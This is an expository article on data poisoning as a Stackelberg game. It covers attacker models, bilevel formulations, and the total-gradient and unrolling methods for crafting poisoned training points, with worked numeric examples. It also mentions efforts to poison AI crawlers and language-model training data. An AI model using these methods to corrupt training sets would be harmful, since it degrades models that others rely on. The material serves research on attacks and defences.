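# Data Poisoning as a Stackelberg Game Between Attacker and Learner

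## Poisoned training data and games with a first mover

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through its training data. The party that trains the model (the learner) gathers examples, often from unvetted sources. A party that wants the model to fail (the attacker) plants bad examples among them or alters existing ones. The attacker can damage the model only through the learner's own training, so to attack well, the attacker has to predict how the learner will train.

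That makes poisoning a natural subject for game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The usual model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first, the other side sees the move and replies, and the first mover chooses with that reply in mind. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it to design attacks on image classifiers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on stopping others from training their models on a reasoning model's outputs, starts from the same setup, with an attacker who commits to a poisoned dataset and a defender who then fits a model to it.

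Which side moves first is less settled than that picture suggests. The order matters because changing it can determine whether an attack happens at all, even when both players' options and preferences stay the same.

### What an attacker can do to a training set

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written $w$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(D, w)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ fits a dataset $D$. For a spam filter, it might add up a penalty for every mislabeled message. The learner trains the model by searching for the $w$ that minimizes the loss on the training set, and hopes that the same $w$ will do well on new examples. Poisoning exploits the fact that the learner minimizes loss on data the attacker has influenced but cares about performance on data the attacker has not touched.

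Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen examples. A backdoor attack trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in an image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls indiscriminate attacks "availability poisoning" because a model that has lost enough accuracy is no longer useful to its owner. Lu and colleagues study only indiscriminate attacks and measure success by the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after poisoned training, in percentage points.

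The oldest known poisoning attacks were indiscriminate. NIST dates the first to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and another to 2008, against spam filters. In the 2008 attack, the attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block real mail. A recent project called Poison Fountain attempts a similar attack on a larger scale. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a near-endless supply of code full of logic errors. At the time of the report, it was unclear whether the companies could simply filter the code out.

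Both attacks inject data, meaning that the attacker adds a set of poisoned points $D_p$ to the clean training set $D_{tr}$ and the learner trains on $D_{tr} \cup D_p$. In other work, the attacker can alter the clean points. Lu and colleagues consider injection the more realistic threat, because altering existing data normally means breaking into the learner's database. The exception is when the data's own publisher alters it. For example, someone who releases photographs may change each one slightly so that a model trained on them performs badly. Researchers call the altered photographs unlearnable examples. The difference matters because injection always leaves the learner some clean data, whereas a publisher can alter every point.

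The size of an injection has a standard measure, the poisoning budget ε, which is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones:

$$|D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|.$$

Because the denominator of ε counts only clean points, the poisoned share of the learner's combined training set is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This share is close to ε only when the budget is small. Suppose a learner has 50,000 clean images. At ε = 0.03, the default budget in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the attacker adds 1,500 images, which make up about 2.9% of the combined set. At ε = 1, the attacker adds 50,000 images, and half of the combined set is poison. No injection, however large, can make the whole set poison, because the clean images remain, but "ε = 1" or "100%" in a chart is easy to misread as total corruption.

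What the attacker knows matters as well, since it determines how well the attacker can predict the learner's reply. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Perfect knowledge: the attacker has the training data, the test data, the target model and the training procedure.
- Training-only: the attacker has everything just listed except the test data.
- Training-data-only: the attacker has the training data and nothing else. Flipping labels, for instance marking spam as legitimate, is an attack that needs no more than this.

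They work at the middle level. Test data are often proprietary, which makes perfect knowledge hard to obtain, and attacks that use only training data are weak and often fail against deep networks. NIST's more general scale runs from white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the system, through various gray-box cases to black-box attacks, where the attacker may only be able to query the model. The two scales do not correspond exactly, because even an attacker with only training data has the learner's dataset, which a black-box attacker lacks.

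### Leaders, followers and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that payoffs in the simplest games only rank the outcomes for each player and don't measure how one player's satisfaction compares with another's. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does.

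Suppose first that the players choose simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without having seen the other's choice, even if they don't act at the same moment. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

Now let one player go first, in full view. This player is the leader and the other is the follower. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* draws the contrast between the two kinds of model: the simultaneous one suppresses the sequence of decisions and treats each player as having settled on a plan once and for all, while the sequential one spells the sequence out. To solve the sequential game, one reasons from its end to its beginning, a method called backward induction. Write $u_L(a,b)$ and $u_F(a,b)$ for the payoffs of leader and follower when the leader plays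 $a$ and the follower plays $b$. For every action $a$ that the leader might take, find the follower's best response,

$$R(a) = \arg\max_b\, u_F(a,b).$$

Then find the leader's best action, given that this reply is coming:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, u_L(a, R(a)).$$

The pair $(a^*, R(a^*))$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium. (If the follower has several equally good replies, the definition needs a rule for ties.)

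The Stackelberg game differs from the Nash game only in the second formula. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's action as fixed and cannot do better by changing their own. A Stackelberg leader cannot take the follower's action as fixed, because it depends on the leader's own action $a$. The leader's best choice may therefore *not* be a best response to what the follower ends up doing. This requires that the leader know the follower will see the move, and that the follower have no way to commit to a reply beforehand.

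### A spammer, a filter and three orders of play

Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*, modeled the contest between an adversary and a learner as a Stackelberg game, with email spam as their main example. A toy contest of this kind is small enough to solve by hand. A spammer decides whether to attack a spam filter, and the learner who runs the filter decides whether to retrain it or leave it as it is. In each cell below, the spammer's payoff comes first and the learner's second, and 4 is the best outcome for either player.

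| | Learner ignores | Learner retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Spammer does not attack | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

The spammer's best outcome is to attack a filter that the learner doesn't retrain, and its worst is to face a retrained filter without having attacked. The learner would most like to face no attack and not have to retrain. Its worst outcome is to be attacked and not retrain.

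*The spammer moves first.* If the spammer attacks, the learner gets 1 from ignoring and 2 from retraining, so it retrains and the payoffs are (2, 2). If the spammer does not attack, the learner gets 4 from ignoring and 3 from retraining, so it leaves the filter alone and the payoffs are (3, 4). The spammer can foresee both replies, so it does not attack, which gives it 3 instead of 2.

*Both move at once.* The spammer can no longer influence the learner's choice. If the learner ignores, attacking yields 4 and restraint yields 3. If the learner retrains, attacking yields 2 and restraint yields 1. Attacking is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates restraint. The learner can work this out too, and the best response to an attack is to retrain. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore attack and retrain, with payoffs (2, 2). Both would be better off with no attack and ignore, but that pair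 is not stable, because a spammer who expects the learner to ignore will attack and get 4.

*The learner moves first.* If the learner ignores, the spammer chooses between payoffs of 4 and 3, so it attacks and leaves the learner with 1. If the learner retrains, the spammer chooses between 2 and 1, so it attacks again and the learner gets 2. The learner anticipates this and retrains, so the result is again (2, 2).

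Changing only the order of moves raises the payoffs from (2, 2) to (3, 4), which is better for both players. A learner who sees the spammer's move before replying can punish an attack and reward restraint, which gives the spammer a reason not to attack. A learner who moves first, or without seeing the spammer's move, can do neither. The spammer would still do better by attacking if the learner were certain to choose "ignore", and it chooses "no attack" only because an attack would lead the learner to retrain.

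The spammer-first game also shows why backward induction is stricter than Nash's condition. The learner's strategy in this game is a plan with a reply to each possible move by the spammer. If the learner plans to retrain whatever happens, the spammer does best to attack, which yields 2 instead of 1. Once the spammer attacks, the learner has no better reply than to retrain, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). But the learner would not follow the plan if the spammer didn't attack, because retraining would then yield 3 and ignoring would yield 4. Game theorists call the plan to retrain anyway a non-credible threat. An equilibrium is "subgame perfect" if every reply is the best one at the moment it is made, and only the (3, 4) outcome qualifies in this game.

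Moving first is not always an advantage, and waiting does not always help the learner. The joint gain exists because the two players' interests partly overlap, since both prefer a quiet stalemate to an attack followed by retraining. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no change in outcome can benefit both, and a player never does better by moving first than by moving second.

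### Where the game came from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the original version in 1934, in a book translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). In his model, a leading firm sets its output first, anticipating how the other firms will set theirs once they see it. In an endorsement of the translation, the economist Eric Maskin said the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

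Game theory entered the study of classifiers through work on spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled a filter against an adversary who disguises messages. Both sides face costs; for example, a spammer who changes an advertisement too much loses sales. The adversary changes the messages the filter meets after training, not the training data, so the attack would now be called evasion rather than poisoning. Dalvi and colleagues defined a Nash equilibrium for the game and proved that one exists in the special case where each possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They considered this approach impractical because it requires knowledge that neither side has and because the number of available actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Instead, they studied a sequence of single moves: a filter trained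 as if no adversary existed, the adversary's lowest-cost successful disguise against that filter, and the best filter against that disguise. The adversary responds to the current filter without looking ahead to the next one, whereas a Stackelberg leader would anticipate the response.

*A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a 2007 workshop paper by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, models an adversary who anticipates the learner's response. The adversary moves first and transforms the "bad" class of items. The learner observes the transformation and builds the classifier with the lowest expected cost. The adversary profits from each bad item that gets through, but the profit shrinks as the disguise moves the item further from its original form. The paper simulates this game on artificial data with six attributes. When both kinds of classification error cost the learner the same,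 the adversary gained 0.193 by doing nothing and 0.495 when disguise carried no penalty. With even a modest penalty, the best transformation found gained only 0.204. When blocking a good item cost the learner ten times as much as admitting a bad one, the adversary gained 0.610 without disguise and 0.983 with penalty-free disguise, because the learner's best response was to let nearly everything through.

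Two years later, Liu and Chawla kept the sequential form and tested it on real spam. They noted that even linear Stackelberg games are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently as they grow. They searched for good moves with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and selection. Their adversary perturbs the entire training set. In 2022, Lu and colleagues studied the game with an attacker who can only add a small batch of points to otherwise clean data. They replaced the genetic algorithm with gradient methods, which are better suited to neural networks.

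## The poisoning game when the attacker moves first

In the version of the game that Lu and colleagues solve, the attacker leads, and its problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,w),\qquad |D_p|=\varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|.$$

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimization problem is a constraint in another. It is easiest to read the inner problem first.

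The inner problem, just after "subject to", is the learner's. $D_{tr}$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ is the set of poisoned points, as before. For any $D_p$, the learner looks for the parameters $w$ that minimize the loss on the two sets together, and $w_*$ is the result. The outer problem is the attacker's. $D_v$ is a validation set of clean examples that the learner does not train on, and $\mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)$ is the poisoned model's loss on them. The attacker wants to maximize this loss but can only affect it indirectly, by changing $D_p$, which changes $w_*$. The last condition is the poisoning budget.

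The validation set stands in for the test data, which this attacker does not have. For their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues set aside 18,000 of the 60,000 training images as $D_v$. The loss is also a stand-in, because the attacker's actual goal is to make the model give wrong answers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) first write the attacker's goal as the share of test points the model misclassifies, then replace it with a loss, which is easier to optimize because it varies continuously with the parameters.

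Recent work keeps this two-level form and varies the details. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one formula for two kinds of attack. The attack is indiscriminate if the outer data are representative of clean data in general, and targeted if they are a few chosen points. Many versions also restrict which points the attacker may plant. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, they usually require a poisoned point either to stay close to a real one or to score below a threshold on a detector the attacker expects the learner to use. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker can only shift the target values of real points, within a total budget.

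### Why the two objectives differ

Both objectives use the same loss function and parameters and differ only in the data. The attacker's objective uses the loss on $D_v$, while the learner minimizes the loss on $D_{tr}\cup D_p$.

The learner wants low test error and the attacker wants high test error, which is why Koh and colleagues describe poisoning as a zero-sum game. But the learner cannot minimize test error, because it does not have the test data and cannot tell which of its training points are poisoned. It has to minimize training loss instead, so the bilevel problem is not zero-sum.

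A learner can remove points that look strange before it minimizes its loss. Koh and colleagues include this step in the inner problem, so the learner trains only on the points that pass its filter. The filter's settings are computed from the combined clean and poisoned data, so the attacker can influence the filter as well as the model.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s and discards points far from the center of their class. When the filter used the true centers, the test error was provably at most about 7%, even with a poisoning budget of 30%. When the filter had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, an attack with the same budget drove the error to 40%. To predict the learner's reply, the attacker therefore has to model the whole training rule, which includes everything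 the learner does between receiving the data and producing the model.

### An illustration: poisoning an average

The following example is invented, and small enough to solve by hand. A learner wants to estimate a mean. It has 100 clean points that lie between −2 and 2 and average 0. The attacker may add 4 points anywhere between −10 and 10, so ε = 0.04. The model is a single number $w$, and the loss is the sum of squared distances from $w$ to the data. The $w$ that minimizes this loss is the ordinary average of all 104 points. Since the clean points sum to 0,

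$$w_*=\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4}{104},$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_4$ are the poisoned points.

Suppose that the attacker's validation data also average 0. The mean squared error of an estimate $w$ on such data is their variance plus $w^2$. The attacker cannot change the variance, so it wants $w_*$ as far from 0 as possible. It puts all four points at 10, which moves the estimate to 40/104 = 0.385 and adds 0.148 to the mean squared error on clean data. (Four points at −10 would do equally well.)

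The attacker's best move depends on the training rule. Suppose the learner knew that genuine points never fall outside [−2, 2] and discarded any point outside that range. Points at 10 would then have no effect, and the attacker's best move would be to place four points at 2. The estimate would shift by only 8/104 = 0.077, and the added error would be about 0.006, a twenty-fifth of what it was without the discarding rule.

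### The zero-sum reduction

Bilevel problems are hard to solve, because every change to the poison changes the outcome of training; the next section takes up the methods. A tempting shortcut is to give the attacker the learner's own training loss to maximize:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,w).$$

This zero-sum reduction treats the attacker and learner as opponents over training loss, including the loss on poisoned points, whereas Koh and colleagues describe a game that is zero-sum in test error.

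Steinhardt and colleagues arrived at this form while trying to certify defenses by finding an upper bound on the damage any attacker could do. If the model does not overfit, its test loss is close to its average loss on the clean training points. Because losses are never negative, the total loss on the clean points cannot exceed the total loss on the clean and poisoned points together. The highest training loss an attacker can force is therefore an approximate upper bound on the test loss it can cause. This bound is close to the real damage only if the model fits the poisoned points well.

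A ceiling that is too high does no harm to someone certifying a defense, who merely ends up with a cautious guarantee. An attacker who climbs toward the same ceiling may cause no damage at all. In the averaging example, the poison raises the training loss by

$$\sum_j p_j^2-104\,w_*^2.$$

The second term has a minus sign, so for points of a given size, the training loss rises *more* when the estimate moves *less*. With all four points at the ends of the allowed range, the possibilities (up to a change of sign) are:

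| Poisoned points | Estimate | Added training loss | Added error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 10 | 0.385 | 384.6 | 0.148 |
| Three at 10, one at −10 | 0.192 | 396.2 | 0.037 |
| Two at 10, two at −10 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

An attacker who maximizes training loss picks the last row, where the poison has no effect on the estimate. The two goals rank these options in opposite orders. In the last row, all 400 units of added loss come from the poisoned points, which lie far from any reasonable estimate. Even in the first row, only 14.8 of the 384.6 units come from clean data.

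Lu and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, pointing out that the loss on the clean data can stay low while the total rises. They also compared the two forms on MNIST at ε = 0.03, with three kinds of model: logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier; a three-layer neural network; and a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

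| Model | Separate objectives | Zero-sum form |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | −0.42 |

A negative drop means the model became more accurate after the attack. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%, so the zero-sum attacker in effect gave the learner useful training data.

The figure for logistic regression needs some caution because, elsewhere in the same paper, Lu and colleagues test the original attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which also uses the zero-sum form, and logistic regression loses 2.55 points, nearly as much as with separate objectives. For the two networks, the figures are identical in both comparisons. Steinhardt and colleagues also used their attack on a linear classifier of film reviews, and 3% poison raised its test error from 12% to 23%. The evidence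 against the zero-sum reduction is therefore good for neural networks but mixed for linear models.

The reduction also tends to make the order of moves irrelevant, so it is a poor tool for studying how that order affects the outcome. With a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues could swap the maximum and the minimum, and the gap between the two versions shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The averaging example has no gap. If the learner had to fix $w$ first and the attacker then placed its points to maximize the total loss, the learner would choose 0 and the added loss would again be 400.

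Koh and colleagues repaired the shortcut. The attacker first picks "decoy parameters", a bad model that has low training error. It then maximizes training loss as before, but uses only points that have low loss under the decoy. In the averaging example, if the decoy is an estimate of 5 and the attacker can use only points whose squared distance from 5 is at most 25, its points must lie between 0 and 10. It can no longer balance points at 10 with points at −10. The placement with the highest training loss is now four points at 10, which is also the most harmful one.

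The repair needs a suitable decoy, a bad model for the attacker to aim for, and the usual way to get one is to train a model on data with many flipped labels. Such training makes linear models perform badly but barely affects neural networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabeled points as there were clean ones, their two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy, so the attacker had no decoy. The objection to the zero-sum form applies only when the learner has some clean points on which the loss can stay low. It doesn't apply when a publisher alters the entire training set, a case that a later section covers.

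### When training has many possible results

In the averaging example, each set of poisoned points leads to exactly one estimate, but training a neural network usually has no unique solution. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that a model with more parameters than training points typically has infinitely many settings that reach the lowest possible training loss. These settings fit the training data equally well but can behave very differently on other data. The attacker's problem is then incomplete, because "the loss after training" could have several values.

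Let $S(D_p)$ be the set of all parameters that minimize the training loss. There are two standard ways to complete the problem:

$$\text{optimistic: }\ \max_{D_p}\ \max_{w\in S(D_p)}\mathcal{L}(D_v,w)\qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic: }\ \max_{D_p}\ \min_{w\in S(D_p)}\mathcal{L}(D_v,w).$$

When several models are equally good for the learner, an optimistic attacker assumes the learner will choose the one that suits the attacker best, while a pessimistic attacker assumes it will choose the one that suits the attacker worst. The names describe the outlook of the attacker, who is the leader in this game, so a learner preparing for the worst case would plan for the attacker's optimistic case.

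The choice can change which poison the attacker uses. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it has three candidate sets:

| Poisoned set | Possible error rates on clean data after training |
|---|---|
| A | 5% or 40% |
| B | 15% |
| C | 3% or 30% |

An optimist compares 40, 15 and 30 and picks A. A pessimist compares 5, 15 and 3 and picks B.

A learner that is indifferent to the attacker fits neither the optimistic assumption, that it breaks ties in the attacker's favor, nor the pessimistic one, that it breaks them against the attacker. To do either, the learner would have to know how each candidate model performs on $D_v$, which it cannot access. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, raise this difficulty for the related problem of tuning training settings, where the inner player should not see the validation data either. Benfield, Coniglio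 and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, suggest that optimism may be reasonable when the learner is the follower, because the learner has no hostile intent, but a lack of hostile intent doesn't give the learner a reason to favor the attacker.

The better argument for optimism is that it makes the problem easier to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that under suitable conditions, such as convexity, the optimistic problem can be rewritten as a single-level one. The pessimistic problem can't be converted so simply, because a solver must also track the worst of the follower's best replies, which in effect adds a third level. This is a reason to solve the optimistic problem, but it isn't evidence that learners break ties in the attacker's favor.

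Real training follows a procedure, which ends at one minimizer rather than another for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Vicol and colleagues show this with dataset distillation, which reverses the goal of poisoning. The leader designs a few artificial training points so that a model trained on them does well on real data. In their toy example, many boundaries separate two artificial points correctly. The optimistic solution also classifies all the real points correctly, and the pessimistic one does as badly on them as possible. Training from scratch finds the boundary with the smallest parameters rather than either of these.

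Arbel and Mairal therefore add a "selection map", a rule that specifies where the follower's optimization ends up from a given starting point. This is the natural model for an attacker who knows the learner's training procedure. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance, since networks usually start from random parameters and see the data in random order. Salas and Svensson (2020), in *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach*, handle uncertainty about the follower by giving the leader a belief, which is a probability distribution over the follower's best replies, and having it maximize its expected payoff. The belief can be "neutral", treating all best replies as equally likely. With even odds, the three sets above have expected error rates of 22.5%, 15% and 16.5%, so the attacker picks A. It would switch to B if it thought the 40% outcome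 had less than a 2 in 7 chance.

There is no reason to expect neural-network training to pick evenly among its minimizers, so the neutral belief is only a starting point. An attacker who knows the procedure can do better by running it several times and averaging the results. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar earlier methods, which optimize the average effect of the poison over several models with different starting points and designs but require a lot of computation. When the learner's procedure is known and stable, it may not matter much which minimizer training reaches. Across three runs of Lu and colleagues' MNIST attack, the standard deviation of the accuracy drop was at most 0.07 points.

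Pessimism makes more sense when the attacker does not know the training procedure. He et al. treat any model with a sufficiently low training loss as a possible result of retraining, and they aim for poison that works even on the one it harms least. They cannot search all such models, so they train one, look for a small change to its parameters that weakens the attack as much as possible, and then improve the poison against the altered model. This covers only models close to the trained one, but in their experiments the resulting poison also worked better on models of other designs. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* takes the worst case over a set of training algorithms, because a company that publishes a model's outputs rarely knows how others will train on them.

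### What the language of games adds

Lu and colleagues concede that their Stackelberg game is equivalent to the bilevel problem in earlier poisoning papers, but they prefer the language of games as "more suggestive" because it highlights the subtlety in the order of moves.

Treating poisoning as a game adds little mathematically to treating it as a bilevel problem. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *Bilevel Programming Problems*, compare the solutions of bilevel problems with the subgame perfect equilibria of two-move games. When each player has finitely many options, every optimistic or pessimistic solution corresponds to such an equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, because a follower in a game can break ties in the leader's favor after one move and against it after another. Suppose the learner's training procedure would lead to the 5% model after set A and to the 30% model after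 set C. The attacker's best choice is then C, which neither the optimist nor the pessimist would pick. Real training procedures could easily behave this way, so the extra equilibria are relevant, but a bilevel problem with a selection map covers them too.

The language of games can also mislead, because a Stackelberg follower sees the leader's move, while the learner in the poisoning game sees only the combined dataset and doesn't know which points the attacker added. If it could see $D_p$ separately, its best reply would be to delete those points, and the attack would fail. The "best response" in the formula is best only in terms of training loss. Unlike the spam filter's owner in the earlier example, this learner also cannot deter an attack, because it trains the same way whether or not there has been one.

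Treating poisoning as a game does make it natural to ask what happens if the learner moves first. That question is easy to miss in a bilevel problem, where the levels are already assigned. Lu and colleagues also tested this order, and their attack did less damage than when the attacker moved first.

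## Solving the game with total gradient descent ascent

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss gives how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and a small step against it lowers the loss. An attacker who wants to raise a loss can step along the gradient instead. The obvious algorithm for the poisoning game is therefore gradient descent ascent, in which the learner steps down its training loss and the attacker steps up the validation loss.

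The attacker's updates in this algorithm never change the poisoned points. Let $x$ be the poisoned points, $f(x,w)=\mathcal L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,w)$ the training loss and $\ell(w)=\mathcal L(D_v,w)$ the validation loss. The poisoned points affect $\ell$ only through the model, so the partial gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ is exactly zero when the model is held fixed. (The zero-sum form avoids this problem because its loss includes the poisoned points, which is part of its appeal.) The attacker needs a gradient that accounts for the learner's retraining.

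### The total gradient

When training has finished, the learner's parameters $w_*(x)$ sit at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_w f(x,w_*(x))=0.$$

If the attacker moves $x$ slightly and the learner retrains, the equation holds again at the new minimum. Both sides can therefore be differentiated with respect to $x$:

$$C+H\,\frac{dw_*}{dx}=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{ww}f,\quad C=\nabla^2_{wx}f.$$

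$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. $C$ describes how the training gradient changes when the poison changes. If $H$ has an inverse, the learner's reaction is $dw_*/dx=-H^{-1}C$, and the chain rule gives the total gradient:

$$D_x\ell=-\,C^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_w\ell$ is the change in parameters that would hurt validation performance most. $H^{-1}$ downweights directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because the learner hardly moves in them. $C^{\top}$ converts the result into changes to the poisoned points. The formula would also include the partial gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ if the leader's objective depended directly on its action, but here it doesn't, so that term is zero.

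Total gradient descent ascent, or TGDA, uses this gradient for the leader and the ordinary one for the follower:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,D_x\ell(x_t,w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\beta\,\nabla_w f(x_t,w_t),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the players' step sizes. Lu and colleagues add one more link to the chain. Their attacker is a neural network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, so the leader adjusts that network's parameters instead of the pixels.

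Earlier work on poisoning had already derived this formula. Lu and colleagues recount that Biggio and colleagues differentiated the same stationarity condition in 2012 to attack support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, and that Koh and Liang reached an equivalent expression in 2017 through influence functions, a tool from statistics. Those attacks generated poisoned points one at a time.

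### The averaging example again

Suppose the learner estimates a mean from 100 clean points that sum to 0 and four attacker points that all equal $x$. The training gradient is $208w-8x$, so $H=208$, $C=-8$ and the learner's reaction is $8/208=1/26$. Moving all four points up by 1 therefore moves the estimate up by about 0.038. Let the attacker's objective be half the squared estimate, $\tfrac12 w^2$, whose derivative is $w$.

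At $x=5$ the estimate is $5/26=0.192$. The partial gradient is 0, but the total gradient is $0.192/26=0.0074$. Because the total gradient is positive, the attacker moves the points up, toward the harmful placement at 10.

At $x=0$ the estimate and the total gradient are both 0, so an attacker who starts there never moves, even though 0 is the *least* harmful place for the points. Starting at 0.01 leads to 10, and starting at −0.01 leads to −10. These two endpoints are equally harmful, but if the attacker could only place points between −4 and 10, the second start would end at −4 and add only 16% as much error as the first. The total gradient only gives the direction in which error increases from the current position, so following it can lead to a local maximum even when a more harmful position exists elsewhere.

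These figures are for a learner that has finished training on the current poison, but TGDA updates the poison before then. If the learner still has the clean estimate, $w=0$, the total gradient is 0 for every $x$, because the clean model minimizes the validation loss and small changes to it have no first-order effect on that loss. The attacker's updates therefore do nothing until the learner has begun to train on the poison. With $\beta=1/416$, each learner step halves the distance to the best response. After one step at $x=5$, the estimate is 0.096 and the total gradient is 0.0037, half its value at the best response.

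### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

With one parameter, inverting $H$ means dividing by 208. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 4 terabytes, before any attempt to invert the matrix.

The attacker never needs the matrix, only the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell$, which is the solution of the linear system

$$Hv=\nabla_w\ell.$$

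The conjugate gradient method solves such systems by successive approximation. Starting from a guess, it measures the remaining error, picks a search direction that does not undo earlier progress, and moves the best distance along it. Its only use of $H$ is to multiply it by one vector per step. Software can compute that product without building $H$, by differentiating twice:

$$Hu=\nabla_w\big(\nabla_w f(x,w)^{\top}u\big),$$

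with $u$ held constant. The expression in parentheses is a single number, so the outer derivative costs about as much as an ordinary training gradient. The same trick finishes the job, because $C^{\top}v=\nabla_x(\nabla_w f^{\top}v)$.

The order of multiplication saves as much computation as the trick does. Computing the learner's full reaction, $H^{-1}C$, requires solving one linear system for every coordinate of the poison. In Lu and colleagues' MNIST setup, the poison set is 3% of the size of the 42,000-image training set, which is 1,260 images of 784 pixels each, or 987,840 coordinates. Multiplying from the right-hand end of the formula requires solving only one system, regardless of the amount of poison. This is what Lu and colleagues mean when they write that TGDA avoids calculating the derivative of the parameters with respect to the poison.

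A solver can also stop early and use an approximate $v$. In *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) allowed at most 16 conjugate gradient steps for one player and 8 for the other when they trained a pair of competing networks to generate handwritten 0s and 1s. A pass through the data took 6.08 seconds with TGDA and 2.78 seconds with a method that used 20 ordinary gradient steps for the follower, so the second-order information roughly doubled the time.

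### Unrolling the learner's training

Another way to get a gradient is to simulate some of the learner's training and differentiate through the simulation. Researchers call this unrolling. From the current parameters $w^{(0)}=w_t$, the attacker computes

$$w^{(j+1)}=w^{(j)}-\beta\,\nabla_w f(x_t,w^{(j)}),\qquad j=0,\dots,k-1,$$

and then steps along the gradient of the final result, treated as a function of the poison:

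$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(w^{(k)}(x_t)\big).$$

The learner's own update is an ordinary gradient step, as in TGDA. In the averaging example, with $x=5$, a clean start and the same $\beta$ as before, unrolling gives:

| Steps $k$ | Estimate after $k$ steps | Its reaction to $x$ | Attacker's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.0192 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.0288 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.0373 | 0.0069 |
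| 10 | 0.192 | 0.0384 | 0.0074 |

A short simulation underestimates both how far the learner will move and how strongly it reacts. After ten steps, the gradient computed from the simulation matches the total gradient to four decimal places.

Lu and colleagues remark that TGDA can be treated as unrolling with $k\to\infty$. The mathematics behind the remark is a geometric series for matrices, which Zhang and colleagues use in a related proof:

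$$\beta\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-\beta H)^i=H^{-1}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one simulated training step. The series converges only if $H$ has positive curvature in every direction and $\beta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the example, that limit is $2/208=0.0096$. At $\beta=0.01$, the simulated estimate overshoots by more with each step, while the formula with $H^{-1}$ still gives 1/26.

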